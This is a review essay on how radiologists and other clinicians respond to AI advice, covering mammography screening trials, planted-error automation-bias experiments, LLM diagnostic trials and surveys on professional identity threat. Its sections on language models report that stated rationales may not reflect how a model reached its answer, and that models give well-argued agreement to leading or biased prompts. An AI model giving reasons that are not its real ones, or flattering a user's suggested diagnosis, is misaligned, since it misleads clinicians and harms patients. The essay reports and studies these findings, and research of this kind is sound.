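In studies of expectations, participants judge an arrangement they have not worked under. The Singapore study is partly of this kind. It surveyed 17 radiologists in one department, 13 of them still in training, who had each read at least 500 mammograms with AI, largely for a research study. Asked what would give them confidence in a product, they rated tests on local patients highest, at 9.3 out of 10, ahead of agreement with national guidelines at 8.8 and the vendor's own analyses at 5.8. Their confidence in using AI as a companion reader was only 5.4. The ratings show that these radiologists would find local tests persuasive, as the managers at Urbanside did when they ran their own pilots, but not that radiologists treat individual marks differently after such a test.

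In the Singapore survey, 53% thought the human view should prevail when radiologist and AI disagreed, and the other 47% preferred a discussion among radiologists. One interviewee predicted that using AI as the second reader would lengthen reading and lead to more discussion of disputed cases. The MASAI researchers had feared the same, but the share of examinations that went to a consensus meeting did not change. However, in MASAI a radiologist had to refer the case, whereas an independent AI reader can send cases to the meeting directly.

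Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, held discussions with nine specialists and seven trainees in July 2024. All agreed that AI could not replace human intelligence and could only help under human supervision. Only a few had worked in organized screening, so their views are weak evidence of how a radiologist uses an AI score at the end of a long screening list.

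Swedish breast radiologists answered a survey in late 2021, when few had used AI. *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* found that 44.7% of the 47 respondents preferred AI as a replacement for one of the two readers, while 12.8% preferred it for triage. The seven interviewed in Stockholm leaned towards a complementary role instead. Experience with AI may have changed opinions, but the studies asked different people different questions. Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024), in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in Mammography Screening*, report from the 2021 survey that 53.2% would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree. They conclude that it remains unclear what kind of critical engagement is expected of radiologists.

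### How readers respond to wrong scores

Radiologists cannot tell from a score alone that it is wrong, so researchers have planted errors to study how radiologists respond. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The wrong suggestions misled inexperienced readers most, but even very experienced readers were right only 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right.

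The experiment tests only the arrangement in which radiologists see the AI's advice while they decide. The AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is not typical of modern screening software, and its ten correct suggestions at the start gave participants a reason to rely on it. The study is still a good reason for caution about showing a verdict too early, but a poor basis for estimating how often doing so causes harm in practice.

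AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to flag a cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Radiologists read them and held consensus discussions without AI, then did so again with AI at least six weeks later. With AI, specificity rose from 67% to 86%, but sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. In this set, that meant 71 fewer false alarms and 23 more missed cancers. Radiologists had dropped some correct suspicions because the software, set to a threshold suited to ordinary screening, had not flagged the examination.

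The study also supports MASAI's premise that knowing how likely cancer is changes how radiologists read. Radiologists who worked without AI through a list in which half the women had cancer found more cancers, and raised more false alarms, than the radiologists who had read the same images in routine screening. A high AI score may similarly make a reader more suspicious. A low score would then make her less suspicious, which is a problem if the score is wrong and she is the only reader.

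In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography* (2025), Gommers and other researchers tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI, the radiologists' AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.97 and their reading time stayed about the same. They looked directly at less of the breast area (9.5% instead of 11.1%) and looked longer at the lesions (4.4 seconds instead of 3.8).

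Reading this way is efficient if the marks are in the right places. But if the AI misses a cancer, the radiologist is a little less likely to find it herself. The experiment could not measure this effect because it had too few cases and the tool was too accurate. The readers also knew that cancer was common in the set.

### Should radiologists and AI have separate roles?

The AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol argued in a 2025 editorial that radiologists and AI should stop working on the same task at the same time. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) quotes Rajpurkar as saying that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". He and Topol think that neither full integration nor complete automation works best, and they propose three models:

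- **AI first:** the AI prepares material, such as a summary of the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist interprets the images, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest.

The planted-error experiments support their diagnosis. Radiologists who cannot see the AI's score cannot be misled by an incorrect one. ScreenTrustCAD showed that one radiologist and a separate AI can match two radiologists. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) cites a British trial with the same result, in which replacing the second reader with AI reduced human reading by 46%.

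But MASAI, the strongest trial in this field, did not separate the roles of radiologist and AI. Its radiologists saw an AI score before they read each mammogram and AI marks while they read it, and they found more cancers without raising more false alarms. The design relied on the influence that Rajpurkar and Topol want to avoid. PRAIM also mixed the roles, because its alerts had the radiologist and the software judge the same image. Either the harm from mixing roles depends on details such as the order of reading, or skilled screening radiologists are less vulnerable than the participants in experiments. The editorial reports no trial of the models it proposes and calls for pilot programmes to test them.

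Separate roles also change who has to settle disagreements with the AI, without making them easier to resolve. In Stockholm, the radiologist reading the scans no longer had to weigh the AI's result, but the people at the consensus meeting did, and they rejected more than 95% of the flags raised only by the AI. In the doctor-first model, somebody still has to check the draft report.

Among the arrangements in use, radiologists scrutinise the AI most when it alerts them after they have judged a mammogram normal, or when it acts as an independent reader. In both cases at least one person has already formed a view, and a radiologist must resolve a specific conflict with the AI. When the AI marks images during reading, radiologists can question the marks but do not have to, so the outcome depends on how often the marks are right and how much time the radiologists have. A low AI score in the work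 list discourages scrutiny before reading starts, although radiologists in MASAI and PRAIM still looked at the images and sometimes disagreed with the score.

Scrutiny of the AI ends altogether only when low-risk cases are removed from radiologists' reading, which is one form of Rajpurkar and Topol's case allocation. In one of the Norwegian scenarios, no radiologist would read examinations with scores of 1 to 5, and two would read the rest. The estimated number of cancers found did not differ significantly from the number in scenarios where a radiologist read everything alongside the AI. However, the estimate was based on old mammograms, and according to the study, no radiologist would be there to catch the AI's mistakes in the removed examinations. A programme could have radiologists read a random sample of these examinations to look for errors. At the rate MASAI recorded for scores of 1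 to 7, one cancer in about 5,000 examinations, a radiologist who reads 50 an hour would need about 100 hours to find one.

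## Do clinicians question language models as they question imaging tools?

A breast radiologist who doubts a mark on a mammogram cannot ask the software about it, but a doctor who doubts a large language model's answer can type another question and get a reply that discusses the patient's symptoms and test results in full sentences. Researchers were optimistic about this early on. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* reported that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, could imitate the steps of clinical reasoning without losing accuracy, and concluded that physicians could use the written rationale to judge whether an answer was likely to be correct.

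Screening software marks images whether or not the radiologist wants help, but a chatbot answers only when asked. Doctors who use one therefore get few of the unrequested false alarms that led breast radiologists to dismiss marks. They also choose which facts about the patient to give the model, so a poor answer may result from what they asked or left out.

### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

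A language model writes its reply one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to calculate how likely each possible next word or fragment is, then selects one. If it gives the diagnosis first, it then writes reasons that fit that diagnosis. Some prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, which researchers call *chain of thought*. The diagnosis then depends partly on the reasoning, but the reasoning may still omit whatever mattered most in the calculation.

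If a doctor describes a patient with swollen lymph nodes and night sweats and adds that a senior colleague suspects lymphoma, a language model may answer lymphoma mainly because of that remark, then list the nodes and the sweats as its reasons. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which explanations did not match how the model had reached its decision and so were of little help in verifying it. A language model is thus as opaque in use as an imaging tool that draws a circle on a scan, but its opacity is harder to notice.

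### Testing one answer

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 50-year-old woman with a lump on the front of her chest wall. The model's diagnosis was synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer. Its rationale described a well-defined nodule that spanned the lining of the lung and the space between two ribs, and that brightened strongly and unevenly after contrast dye. Four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis, but the woman had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, which is usually benign.

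A doctor who checked the rationale only against the scan would have found that it matched, but the diagnosis could still have been wrong, because solitary fibrous tumours can also be well defined and brighten strongly. She would have learned more by asking the model which other tumours could look like this and which findings would tell them apart, then looking on the scan for any findings in its answer. She could also enter the case in a new conversation, where the first answer would not influence the second. Agreement between the two answers would be weak evidence, since the same model can make the same mistake twice, and a tissue sample would be much stronger evidence.

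Urbanside's chest radiologists likewise checked their tool's marks against the images and earlier scans. Asking a language model more questions can help clinicians decide where to look, but its answers are not independent evidence.

Asking again can also make the answer worse. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a test in which researchers entered 400 questions in the style of radiology board exams, each with a neutral prompt and with three prompts that contained a form of cognitive bias, such as an appeal to authority. One researcher said that the user "brings their own views, biases and heuristics into the model". A doctor who asks, "Isn't this more likely to be a fibrous tumour?" may get a well-argued yes even if the tumour is not fibrous.

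### What clinicians ask, and what they check

*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman and colleagues, 2025) identifies four common ways of entering a case, based on interviews with 22 American physicians about their work with a GPT-4 chatbot. Chat logs from a trial on chest pain, described in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, show that many physicians pasted in the whole case. Others asked about the guidelines for a patient with a certain type of heart attack and risk score, or about which treatments improve outcomes.

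A doctor can check the answers to some of these questions more easily than others. When she asks about a guideline, she can look it up and see whether the model reported it correctly. If she pastes in a whole case, the model has more information to work with, but it gives a judgement about one patient, and no document contains the correct answer.

*I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge* (Kerman, Siden and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a physician interviewed for the study. A doctor can check a chatbot's answer against her own knowledge in seconds, without another source. This works well in her own specialty, but it fails when she asks about something she does not know, which is when she needs help most.

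In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians' scepticism often arose because they could not see how the model had gathered evidence for its conclusion. The researchers think physicians in high-risk situations are unlikely to adopt a conclusion without a transparent justification. These findings describe physicians' views of language models, while trials show how they act when a model gives them an answer.

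### Doctors who score lower than the model they can use

The first large disappointment came from the trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 50 American physicians spent an hour on up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

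The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median score of 92%.

Physicians would have scored about 92% if they had pasted in each case with that prompt and copied out the reply. Those in the trial either got worse replies or did not use the good ones. Goh and colleagues emphasize worse replies and recommend training in writing prompts. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, they also suggested that physicians may have anchored on their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial tested none of these explanations.

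The scoring may have favoured the model too. Physicians had about nine minutes per case and earned points for each finding they wrote down, while a language model can fill in every box at once. Other physicians had already summarised the cases, so the model did not have to question or examine anyone. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a doctor.

The same group then tested decisions about patient care. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five cases, and half of the physicians used GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarizes the result Goh and colleagues published in 2025. They may have benefited more than in the first trial because a management question has several acceptable answers and a list of options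 reminds doctors of steps they would have left out. They may have taken longer because they considered the replies carefully, or only because the replies were long.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues tried to improve how clinicians and the model work together. They instructed a custom version of GPT-4 to collaborate on the diagnosis, and tested it both as a first opinion and as a second opinion. *AI Consilium* reports that clinicians made better diagnoses with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

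*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a much larger benefit in a trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on AI. Between December 2024 and May 2025, those with access to a language model scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

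The trial can't establish whether the course explains the difference from the American result, because both groups had taken it and only access to the model varied. The physicians without the model also scored far lower than their counterparts in the American trial, which left more room for improvement. Testing the training would require giving everyone the model but only half of them the course.

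GPT-4 is now an old model, and these trials show how doctors used early chatbots. Doctors with a model did not clearly outperform the model alone in any of them. If they had questioned its answers effectively, they should have outperformed it by keeping most of the correct ones and correcting some of the wrong ones. The trials did not measure how often they did either.

### When researchers plant the errors

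Trials that plant errors in a language model's advice can measure whether clinicians question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one such trial, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of those cases.

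Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. Their first choice was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The flawed set included three cases with sound advice. If physicians given that set did as well on those three cases as the other group did, their first choice was correct in about 62% of the cases with planted errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7).

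By that estimate, they reached the right diagnosis in about three of every five cases despite wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced readers were right in only 46% of the cases with planted errors. Doctors may find errors in text easier to catch than a wrong score on an image. But the doctors using the language model could also choose not to consult its recommendations, so some may have been right because they never read the wrong advice.

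The researchers probably overstate the effect of automation bias by attributing the whole loss to it. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may simply reflect help that doctors did not get from the flawed recommendations. A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion when she has no idea what is wrong with the patient has not ignored her own evidence.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated the design with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and tried to make physicians more careful. Their 72 physicians had also had AI training, and three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour beside each recommendation. The researchers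 calculated the rating and colour by averaging ratings from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light showed physicians which recommendations to doubt but not why. Physicians may therefore scrutinise answers more usefully when they know how reliable each one is than when they have more text to read. But Qazi and colleagues tested the two cues together, so the effect of each is unknown. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. When a model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make it too, and the light would stay green.

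### Do better reasons make doctors better judges?

Spitzer and colleagues varied the model's explanations, which none of the planted-error trials did. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. They left GPT-4's own mistakes in place.

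| What the radiologist saw | Share of cases in which the model was right | Gain over radiologists working alone | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points, not significant | 63% to 80% |
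| Step-by-step reasoning, then one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.

Radiologists followed the first item on the ranked list most of the time even when it was wrong, although the list looks like good medical practice because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses. In three of the 20 cases, the right answer was lower on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options seem complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

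The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the model's mistakes, but its figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30%) as with almost no explanation (25% to 31%). The difference was in how often they accepted correct diagnoses. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained errors, 94% of the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted the diagnosis, compared with 81% of those who saw the plain output. The radiologists seem to have judged the diagnosis more than the reasons given for it.

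The comparison is imperfect because the model made mistakes on different cases in each format, and only four to seven mistakes per format. When the researchers considered only cases the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. Part of the 12.2-point gain may therefore come from the model answering more accurately with that prompt.

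*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* gives another reason for doubt. In this study of rare blood diseases, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists. When the model's output was biased, the gains shrank markedly, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore them.

### Readers who can criticise the reasons

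The Seoul National University Hospital study that included the woman with the chest tumour is the source of the claim that written rationales help readers who can criticise them and mislead those who can't. It appeared in *Radiology* on August 11, 2026. Ten readers interpreted 100 chest cases, first alone and then with a model. A GPT-5 setup received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases, while a GPT-4o setup received the images themselves and was right in 27%.

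The researchers rated the quality of each rationale. Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). Greater expertise made readers less likely to accept incorrect suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of an event change, and the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

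Suppose that readers reject 30% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of incorrect ones, so the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, in each case. If an improvement in the rationales changed the odds by these ratios, readers would reject about 25% of correct suggestions and accept about 42% of incorrect ones.

| Errors per 100 cases | Model right in 76 | Model right in 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions rejected | 23, falling to 19 | 8, falling to 7 |
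| Incorrect suggestions accepted | 7, rising to 10 | 22, rising to 31 |
| Total | 30, falling to 29 | 30, rising to 38 |

Better rationales add about eight errors per 100 cases with the less accurate model but hardly change the total with the more accurate one. The starting figure of 30% is invented, but the pattern is a reason for a hospital to find out how often a model is right before it pays for better-written explanations.

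In another case in the study, a good rationale helped. A 61-year-old man with diabetes had a cough and shortness of breath, and three of the five readers first chose a wrong diagnosis. The model answered mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, and its rationale pointed to a ring-shaped pattern on the scan and rapidly growing cavities. All five readers then chose the correct diagnosis. They could see the ring on the scan themselves, as readers in the other case could see the features of the supposed sarcoma. Because the features were real in both cases, readers needed to know which other diseases produce them.

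RT Medical, a company blog that also describes the study, quotes the researchers' view that explainability "benefits those able to critically appraise it". Ten readers are too few to establish how much expertise that appraisal requires. The Seoul researchers also attribute a rise in accuracy from 27% to 76% to the written descriptions, but the two setups used different models, so the descriptions may explain only part of the gain.

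### Reasons with sources

A doctor can check a rationale more easily if it comes with references. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with links to its sources. They put 16 questions to each of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer.

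Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34% if none did. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

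Trusting supported answers was reasonable, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in its sources, and 66% of the time when they didn't. But a source can be genuine and on the right subject without answering the question. For instance, a guideline may recommend a drug for a skin disease in general, while the patient in the question is pregnant.

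The most alarming figure rests on 23 decisions. The researchers also did not assign the support at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. But the researchers asked them to rate every source, which probably made them read more closely than they would between patients. Checking the references without hurry still left most of these doctors worse off when the answer was wrong.

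### Unrequested advice in Nairobi clinics

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases rather than real consultations. Penda Health, however, which runs 24-hour primary care clinics in Nairobi, has put a language model into ordinary consultations. Korom and colleagues describe how it did this in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Penda first built decision trees into its electronic records. These gave reminders about some common conditions but could not cover the variety of problems its clinicians saw. It then tried an early assistant based on a language model and noticed some improvements in care after clinicians received the feedback.

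The team still had to rework the tool, called AI Consult, so that it would step in at important decisions without causing alert fatigue, and had to work closely with clinicians to get them to use it. Hospitals with sepsis alerts faced the same two problems. A language model that comments without being asked is an alert, and its explanations take time to read. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the plain output averaged 63 words and the step-by-step reasoning averaged 189. At 240 words a minute, a clinician who sees 40 patients a day would need about 10 minutes to read the short version for every patient and 31 minutes to read the long one, plus any time spent checking them.

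Penda's experience suggests that good writing alone is not enough to make clinicians attend to advice. They can also give too much weight to advice that arrives mid-consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, software offered suggestions while the doctor was still forming ideas, and the researchers noticed a sign of overreliance.

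### More scrutiny or less?

On this evidence, clinicians scrutinize a model's answers less on average when it explains them in words, although the explanations make more scrutiny possible. Better reasons and supportive sources led doctors to accept more answers, including wrong ones. Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses no more often when they saw step-by-step reasoning than when they saw only an answer. Readers with more expertise were better at resisting wrong answers, but they also gain the least from the help.

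Urbanside's breast radiologists, by contrast, dismissed most of their tool's marks, but they had already read the images. A doctor who consults a chatbot often has no firm view yet and has asked for an answer. Imaging tools can also mislead doctors when their advice comes early, so the timing of advice may matter more than its wording.

Doctors could write down their own diagnosis before they open the chatbot. In the Seoul study, readers who were confident in their own view accepted fewer wrong suggestions. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, and helped little afterwards. A hospital that wants its doctors to question a language model may have to accept that they will also reject some correct answers.

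## Do doctors resist diagnostic AI because it threatens their status?

Doctors who reject correct advice from an AI may be protecting their position as experts. If so, they would resist even a tool that was accurate, quick to open and able to explain its results. *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl, 2022) defines professional identity as how people define themselves in terms of their work. An identity threat is an experience that a person takes as a sign of harm to that identity. Doctors form a strong professional identity early in training, so they could see a tool that does part of their work as a threat to it.

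An AI tool may threaten a radiologist's sense of competence if it does in a second what took her ten years to learn. It may threaten her profession's standing if surgeons use it to read scans themselves and stop asking for her opinion. It may also threaten her job if the hospital needs fewer radiologists. These threats can occur separately. For example, radiologists could lose standing but all stay employed, or one could feel less competent even as the profession prospers. The table gives examples of how a radiologist might respond to each threat.

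| Threat to | Rejection | Avoidance | A new role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Overrules advice because it contradicts her | Leaves results unopened that might show her to be wrong | Spends more time on work the tool cannot do, such as talking to patients |
| The profession's standing | Opposes giving the tool to other specialists | Uses the tool only when colleagues cannot see | Takes charge of choosing and checking the tools |
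| Her job | Opposes buying the tool | As a student, chooses another specialty | Trains in procedures such as biopsies |

Most of these actions could have other causes. A radiologist may overrule a mark because it is wrong, or leave results unopened because they load slowly. To show that threatened status is the cause, researchers need evidence about motives as well as behaviour.

### A survey of medical students and physicians

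Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl surveyed 164 medical students and 42 physicians between autumn 2017 and spring 2019. Everyone read a description of Sherlock, a fictional system modeled on IBM's Watson. In the description, a doctor asks Sherlock about a patient and receives a one-page treatment recommendation and up to 40 pages of explanation. Its recommendations agree with those of renowned panels of cancer specialists 90% of the time.

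Participants then rated their agreement with a series of statements. Those on *professional recognition* concerned expert status and rank, such as the fear that physicians would lose their expert status. Those on *professional capabilities* concerned control over decisions and the care of patients. The self-threat scale included "Using Sherlock makes me feel less competent". Four statements measured resistance, including one about not wanting Sherlock to change how they make clinical decisions.

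| | Students, average | Physicians, average | Correlation with resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.13 | |
| Threat to capabilities (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.72 | 0.53 |
| Threat to recognition (1 to 5) | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.38 |
| Self-threat (1 to 6) | 2.78 | 1.92 | 0.49 |

People who felt more threatened in any of these ways were more resistant. (The article's abstract describes the link with self-threat as negative, but the correlation in the results is positive.) The researchers then used a regression to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with resistance when the others were held constant. Threat to capabilities had a clear association, with a coefficient of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.55). The coefficient for threat to recognition was 0.06 (−0.08 to 0.19), which is compatible with no association.

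The survey only weakly supports the claim that doctors resist AI to protect their status, if status means recognition, as it usually does. Jussupow and colleagues argue that a threat to recognition increases resistance indirectly, by lowering people's sense of their own worth. Their figures are consistent with this, but participants answered all the questions at one sitting, so the survey cannot show which feeling came first.

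The capabilities scale is hard to interpret for another reason. One of its statements is the fear that physicians using the system will be "less able to treat their patients well". A doctor who agrees may be worried about her patients rather than herself. Other statements, about losing control over decisions, nearly restate the resistance questions, which would raise the correlation.

Students felt more threatened than physicians, although they had less status to lose. The researchers suggest that experienced physicians believe they have skills no system can replace, while students have yet to acquire them. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, found the same difference among 93 students and 65 clinicians in Germany. Their participants' sense of threat was not significantly associated with how much they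 expected AI to improve medical practice. But the statement on the threat scale that participants agreed with most was that doctors will have to keep updating their skills because of AI, which a doctor can believe without feeling threatened.

Neither survey provides much evidence about radiologists. Hardly any took part in the earlier one, and its participants had little familiarity with such systems. Some students, however, described plans that resemble avoidance or a new role, such as concentrating on soft skills and leaving analysis to AI.

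### Loan consultants who lost the decision

The clearest account of a threatened professional identity comes from a bank. For *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) interviewed 39 loan consultants, 14 managers and 11 people at the company that supplied the bank's software. An early version of the software gave recommendations that consultants could change or ignore. From 2017 a new version, called CleverLoan in the paper, decided on loans of up to $100,000 by itself. Consultants typed in the customer's details, read out the decision and could not overrule it. The supplier did not tell the bank's staff how the system reached its decisions.

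Consultants who used to make these decisions themselves had seen themselves as problem solvers, and one had felt like the mayor or pastor of a town. Now they felt like data entry assistants. The software also let the bank move people from the front desk into the same job after a short course. These newcomers liked being able to call themselves consultants and to point to the screen when a customer disputed a rejection.

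The experienced consultants could not reject the system's decisions, so they protected their identity in other ways. They sold customers additional products and contacted people who, according to the software, were applying for credit elsewhere. They told the researchers that newcomers would be helpless if the system went down. Some worked out which answers led to rejection and changed them. For example, a consultant could enter two years of residence in Germany instead of one, because the software did not check this. The supplier then introduced software to detect such changes.

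Strich and colleagues compare the loan consultants with librarians, who at first disparaged internet search engines and later built a new role around them. The researchers doubt that the consultants could do the same, because librarians could use search engines as they liked, whereas CleverLoan left its users nothing to decide.

Doctors who use today's diagnostic tools are in a position closer to that of the consultants before 2017, because they can overrule the result and they sign the report. The bank study shows how experts may react when a system takes over the decision that defined their work, but it is weak evidence about doctors who can dismiss a tool's mark at a glance. The evidence that some consultants altered data is fairly strong, because a former chief executive of the supplier confirmed it.

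### How clinicians judge colleagues who use AI

A doctor who has nothing against an AI tool may still worry about what colleagues will think if she relies on it. Yang, Dai and colleagues tested whether that worry is reasonable in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025). In August and September 2024, 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, read about a physician who recommended a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The recommendation was the same in every version, but the physician either used no AI, used generative AI to verify her decision, or used it as her main tool for making the decision.

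| The physician used | Clinical skill (1 to 7) | Competence (1 to 7) | Patient's experience of care (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| AI to verify a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| AI as the main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

The low marks for the physician who relied mainly on AI may not reflect prejudice, since a reader could reasonably infer that she had done less of the thinking. The middle row is stronger evidence of prejudice, because that physician made her own decision and then checked it with AI, yet was still rated almost a full point lower for skill. The same clinicians rated AI as moderately useful for accurate assessment, at 4.30 out of 7.

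The experiment measured first impressions of a stranger described in a short text, but colleagues know much more about one another. The clinicians were volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000. They judged a doctor who chose to use generative AI, and might not think less of a radiologist for opening AI results that her department produces for every scan.

Other experiments suggest that the penalty depends on the question and the setting. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, German physicians judged how reasonable a fictional colleague's treatment decision was. When the AI recommended something other than standard care, they judged accepting the advice about as reasonable as rejecting it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) reports no penalty for disclosing AI use among software engineers who reviewed each other's code in a setting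 where using AI was normal. Doctors' loss of reputation may also shrink as more of them use AI.

Patients may also think less of doctors who use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician's competence at 3.85 when the description did not mention AI and at 3.66 when it mentioned AI for diagnosis. Their willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* reports a similar effect among 1,030 people who judged advertisements for family doctors. The effect was stronger among younger participants.

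None of these experiments shows that doctors use AI less because of such judgements. The best evidence that people do so comes from other workers. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI advice when the manager who would evaluate them could see how much they used it. The researcher also paid some of them to rank other workers by expected performance, and they sometimes ranked a worker who had relied less on AI above one who was ten percentage points more accurate.

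Colleagues' opinions can also make doctors more willing to use a tool. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of a chest X-ray tool, one primary care doctor expected to use the tool less if many others ignored it, while another wanted to use it more if the team found it useful. Most of the doctors had heard good things about it from colleagues.

### Radiologists' standing and radiologists' jobs

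Radiologists seem to worry more about their status than their jobs. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, a review of Italian research, describes a 2021 survey in which 60.3% of radiologists named a loss of reputation compared with other doctors as a risk of AI. In the same survey, 88.9% were not afraid of losing their jobs, and 77% favoured AI. *Health Care Professionals’ Concerns About Medical AI and Psychological Barriers* summarizes a survey in which Swiss radiologists feared losing territory to other specialties, while medical students thought AI might threaten diagnostic radiologists.

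These answers fit the job market for radiologists. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Vacancy rates were also at a record high, and the average income was $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. The United Kingdom has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to a figure that Beger and colleagues cite.

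Mousa attributes the demand for radiologists partly to the narrowness of the tools, most of which look for a single condition, and partly to insurers and regulators, who are reluctant to let software read scans alone. Faster reading can also create more work. When a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity on CT scans rose by 98% within a year, and nobody lost their job. Imaging per insured patient in the United States rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

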